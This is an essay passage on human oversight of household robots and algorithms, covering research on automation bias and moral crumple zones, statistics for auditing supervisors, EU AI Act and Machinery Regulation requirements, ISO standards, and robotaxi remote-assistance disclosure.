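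Green concludes that people cannot reliably provide any of these kinds of oversight. They sometimes trust the algorithm too much, as when police in London judged face-recognition matches to be correct at three times the true rate. They also override it badly. Judges in several parts of the United States often rejected an algorithm's advice to release defendants, which inflated detention rates.

Green's second objection is that these policies make a poor algorithm look safe and shift blame to whoever operates it. Detroit police arrested a man because of a false face match. The companies behind the system blamed its users, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Green argues that if officials do not trust an algorithm without frequent overrides, they should improve it or stop using it.

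*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this shifting of blame after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human operator similarly absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation. Her main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps.

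The operators made the accident worse, as Elish acknowledges. But the designers had left out an indicator the operators needed, and the managers had kept the reactor running for weeks despite problems with a clogged pipe. Less than two weeks after the accident, a newspaper blamed it mainly on "human error" in a front-page headline.

A household robot company could create a moral crumple zone just by logging the decision about the starter as "approved by remote worker." The worker would appear to have made the decision, even if they had only a photograph of gray paste and five seconds to answer.

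Much of Green's evidence concerns predictions about people, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again. People have to act on such predictions before anyone can check them. But a supervisor can often see that a robot arm is holding the wrong bowl, so Green's conclusion may be too pessimistic for visible mistakes. It applies more directly when the supervisor has no better information than the planner.

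### When imperfect oversight still reduces harm

Sterz and colleagues reply that human oversight should not be dismissed altogether, citing studies in which people did catch a machine's errors. Green himself mentions one of these studies, where child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania overrode many of an algorithm's mistakes. Supervisors can miss some errors and still be worth having, but they must prevent more harm than they cause.

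Suppose a fleet of robots would have 20 dangerous failures a year without supervisors. Supervisors prevent 12 of these but cause 3 new ones, for example by taking over an arm and knocking a hot pan off the stove. The total falls from 20 to 11, a reduction of 45 percent. A company that counted only the prevented failures would report a reduction of 60 percent.

The supervisors prevented 12 failures and caused 3, so they did more harm than good if the failures they caused were, on average, more than four times as bad as the ones they prevented.

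The benefit of oversight also depends on whether the company takes more risks because it has supervisors, which is Green's worry about false security. In this example, supervisors miss 40 percent of dangerous failures. If the company relies on them and releases a worse robot with N dangerous failures, the total is 0.4N + 3, assuming that interventions still cause three. This total reaches 20 when N is 42.5, so oversight stops helping once the robot's underlying failures slightly more than double.

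The comparison also needs enough data. Suppose robots failed 11 times with supervisors and 20 times without them, over the same number of tasks. If the supervisors made no difference, a gap at least that large would still occur about 15 percent of the time. A company would need more runs to be confident that the supervisors helped, and it should do the unsupervised runs in simulation or in a test kitchen with nobody in the robot's reach.

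Even when oversight reduces harm overall, it may be unfair to blame a supervisor for one of the 8 failures that got through. Fairness depends on what the supervisor could have seen and done at the time.

### An audit of the whole arrangement

Green wants government agencies that plan to adopt an algorithm to first provide evidence that people can oversee it, and to submit that evidence to public review. A robot company could do a similar audit before releasing a product, and again after any major change to the software or staffing. The audit has to test the robot, the supervisor and the connection between them together, because a failure in any one of them can leave the robot without effective oversight.

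| Test | What to record | What it mainly tests |
|---|---|---|
| Plant failures during ordinary shifts | Failures detected and needless stops | Epistemic access and self-control |
| Time each stop | Seconds from the start of the failure until the robot's behavior changes | Causal power |
| Pause the robot and ask about its state | The supervisor's answer and the true state | Epistemic access |
| Rehearse takeovers and surges | Mistakes after each takeover and the longest wait | Causal power |
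| Review past interventions | Any that were needless, wrong or harmful | All four conditions |

The auditor could plant a failure by having a test robot carry a bowl of flour and water toward the bin, without warning the supervisor. The planted failures should include mistakes the robot carries out smoothly, like this one, as well as obvious ones like a dropped plate, and some should come late in a shift. The test should also include long stretches in which nothing goes wrong. Otherwise it will measure how well supervisors watch during an unusually eventful hour.

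As in the fridge-or-bin test, a perfect score proves less than it seems to. If supervisors miss a share m of all failures, the chance that they catch 60 in a row is (1 − m)^60. This equals 5 percent when:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) = 0.049

So a supervisor who misses none of 60 planted failures could still have a true miss rate of about 5 percent, at 95 percent confidence. A quick way to estimate this limit is to divide 3 by the number of failures. The limit rises quickly once there are any misses:

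| Missed out of 60 | Measured miss rate | Highest true rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 4.9% |
| 1 | 1.7% | 7.7% |
| 3 | 5.0% | 12.4% |

For a fleet with 1,000 dangerous failures a year, a miss rate of 4.9 percent would mean 49 missed failures. The calculation also assumes that the planted failures are independent and resemble real ones. Sixty trials with dropped plates provide no evidence about whether supervisors would catch failures involving starters, and if one excellent supervisor handled all sixty, they provide little evidence about that supervisor's colleagues. The company should also fix the number of trials in advance, so that it cannot stop early when its record happens to be clean.

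Timing for intervention latency has to start when the failure begins. Suppose the arm grips the wrong bowl at 0 seconds, an alarm sounds at 14, the supervisor presses stop at 17, and the arm halts at 18. A company that timed only the supervisor's response to the alarm would report 3 seconds, but the intervention latency is 18 seconds. As with takeover times, an average can hide a few very slow stops, so the most useful figure is the share of failures that the supervisor stopped before they did harm.

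For questions about the robot's state, the auditor should report a separate score for each state. If the auditor pauses the robot 100 times and it is carrying out a step in 80 of them, a supervisor who always answers "carrying out a step" is right 80 percent of the time overall, but misses all 20 occasions when the robot was retrying, waiting for an answer or under someone else's control.

Takeover rehearsals should begin while the worker is busy with another robot and continue until after the worker hands back control. To test a surge in help requests, the auditor could have most of a test fleet request help at once while only the usual night staff are on duty. Waymo had such a surge during the San Francisco blackout. The results should include the longest wait and the number of robots that reached a safe fallback state without help.

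Someone other than the supervisor should review a sample of approvals as well as stops, using the images the supervisor had at the time. A record of stops does not include mistaken approvals, which can do as much damage as a missed alarm.

Fitting intentions are the hardest condition to test because people behave better when they think someone is checking, but the auditor can examine their incentives. Sterz and colleagues warn that if people must file a report after every override, they may let errors pass to avoid justifying themselves. Paying workers by the number of requests they answer could have a similar effect. If needed stops become rarer after a company introduces such a rule, the rule is probably weakening the oversight.

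### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the best-known legal requirement for human oversight, obliges providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, override it, and stop it in a safe state. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the article's term for their tendency to rely on the system too much.

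Sterz and colleagues find this list uneven, because a stop button is very specific while understanding a system's limits could mean almost anything. They also ask why the article singles out automation bias when exhaustion and other biases matter too, and why it covers the system's output but not its input. For the kitchen supervisor, the input includes the camera image that did not show what was in the bowl.

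Awareness of automation bias is also a weak target, since warnings alone did little to reduce the bias in experiments. Article 14 sets no minimum detection rate or maximum intervention time, so a provider could supply a stop button and a page about automation bias without measuring whether anyone catches a failure.

The EU has also postponed these duties. According to the National Law Review, an amendment called the AI Omnibus took effect on July 27, 2026, and moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. For AI built into regulated products, the new date is August 2, 2028.

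More importantly for robots, the amendment (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*) also removed machinery from the products to which the AI Act's high-risk rules apply directly. The Act's Article 14 will therefore not apply directly to a robot that counts as machinery. Instead, the European Commission has to write equivalent requirements into the EU's Machinery Regulation.

The Commission has until August 2028 to do this, a gap that Ståhl and Romani (2026) criticize in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*. Until then, manufacturers may rely on technical standards written for the AI Act, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, but Ståhl and Romani argue that standards cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee. They also fear that a narrower definition of "safety component" could exclude systems such as AI-assisted braking.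 In the kitchen, software that stops the arm near a hand is probably a safety component, but a planner that decides what to throw away may not be, so these rules might not cover the starter at all.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), has not been delayed, and Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) confirms that it will apply from January 20, 2027. The regulation requires autonomous mobile machinery to have a supervisory function that sends information to a remote supervisor and alerts them to dangerous situations that require them to act. The supervisor must be able to stop and restart the machine, or move it to a safe position, but only while they can see the area where it is working, directly or through cameras.

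These rules come closer to the supervisor's job than Article 14 does. They address causal power and epistemic access, and they account for the danger of restarting a machine remotely without being able to see the area. But they concern the equipment, so a manufacturer can build everything they require and still assign the alerts to someone already helping another robot. They also apply only to mobile machines, which would probably include a walking household robot but not an arm fixed to a counter.

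### What the technical standards cover

Technical standards could supply the missing numbers, but so far they mostly concern the robot. The 2025 version of ISO 10218 covers the industrial robot and its installation (The Robot Report, *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul*, 2025). A test of the robot's stop function can show that the arm halts when someone presses the button, but not whether a supervisor would notice the problem in time to press it.

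The standard also does not address the risks of a robot that moves around, according to a proposal submitted to ISO. ISO 25785-1, a separate standard for robots that balance actively, had reached the committee draft stage by mid-2026, according to ISO. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, by Novanta, a company that takes part in the work, says that development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, so publication is unlikely before 2028. ISO 25785-1 will apply only to industrial settings.

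For household robots, ISO is revising ISO 13482, its 2014 standard on personal care robots. IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) reports that the proposed update covers hazards, risk assessment and different situations of use, but contains no limits or test methods. In September 2026, Le Fil Robotique described a guide reviewing five ISO texts meant to cover humanoids and legged robots, none of which had been published when the guide was written.

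A manufacturer that wants to test its supervisors in 2026 therefore has to choose its own pass mark. It should publish the mark and the reasons for it before the audit, because a company that picks one afterwards can always find a figure it meets.

### What outsiders need to know

Robotaxi companies show how little outsiders can learn when disclosure is voluntary. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven of them how often their remote workers help their cars. All seven refused to say, according to a report his office published in March. According to TechDaily's *Robotaxi Companies Refuse to Reveal Remote Assistance Usage*, Waymo and May Mobility called the figure confidential business information, and Tesla did not address the question in its reply.

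The companies have a plausible commercial reason to withhold how much human help their cars receive, because a competitor could use the figure to estimate their staffing costs. But they also advertise their cars as autonomous, and outsiders can't judge that claim without the figure. A regulator could collect the figures in confidence and publish comparable totals.

The rate alone would not be enough. Suppose two companies each run their robots for 10,000 hours:

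| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions | 500 | 100 |
| Dangerous failures by the robots | 40 | 40 |
| Stopped before they did harm | 36 | 20 |
| New failures caused by interventions | 2 | 1 |
| Harmful failures in total | 6 | 21 |

Company B's robots need a person one fifth as often as Company A's, so they look more autonomous. But they do three and a half times as much harm. If the companies published only their intervention rates, customers would probably choose the more dangerous robot, and Company A would have a reason to discourage its supervisors from stepping in.

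The figures also need common definitions. Most of the companies' remote workers only give advice, but Tesla's can drive a car themselves at up to 10 miles per hour. Answering one question and steering for a minute should not each count simply as one intervention. Outsiders need the number of hours or miles driven, the type and length of each intervention, and the average and longest waits.

They also need to know how often the machine rejects bad advice. All seven companies assured Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous guidance, yet the Waymo in Austin drove past a school bus after a remote worker gave it a wrong answer. A company could test its assurance by sending wrong answers to cars on a closed track and publishing how many the cars followed.

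In a letter asking the US road safety regulator to investigate, Markey (2026) wrote that remote assistance may be an important backup. His office also announced that he was preparing a bill that would set standards for remote workers' qualifications and network delays and impose reporting requirements (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

Intervention logs don't show the most important figure, the number of dangerous failures that everyone missed. To estimate it, an independent reviewer would have to watch a random sample of recordings in which no one intervened. For household robots, these recordings show the inside of people's homes, so owners would have to agree first. The reviewer would also need to know what each owner wanted to keep, because a recording of a robot emptying a bowl of sourdough starter into the bin looks just like one of a robot correctly throwing out waste.
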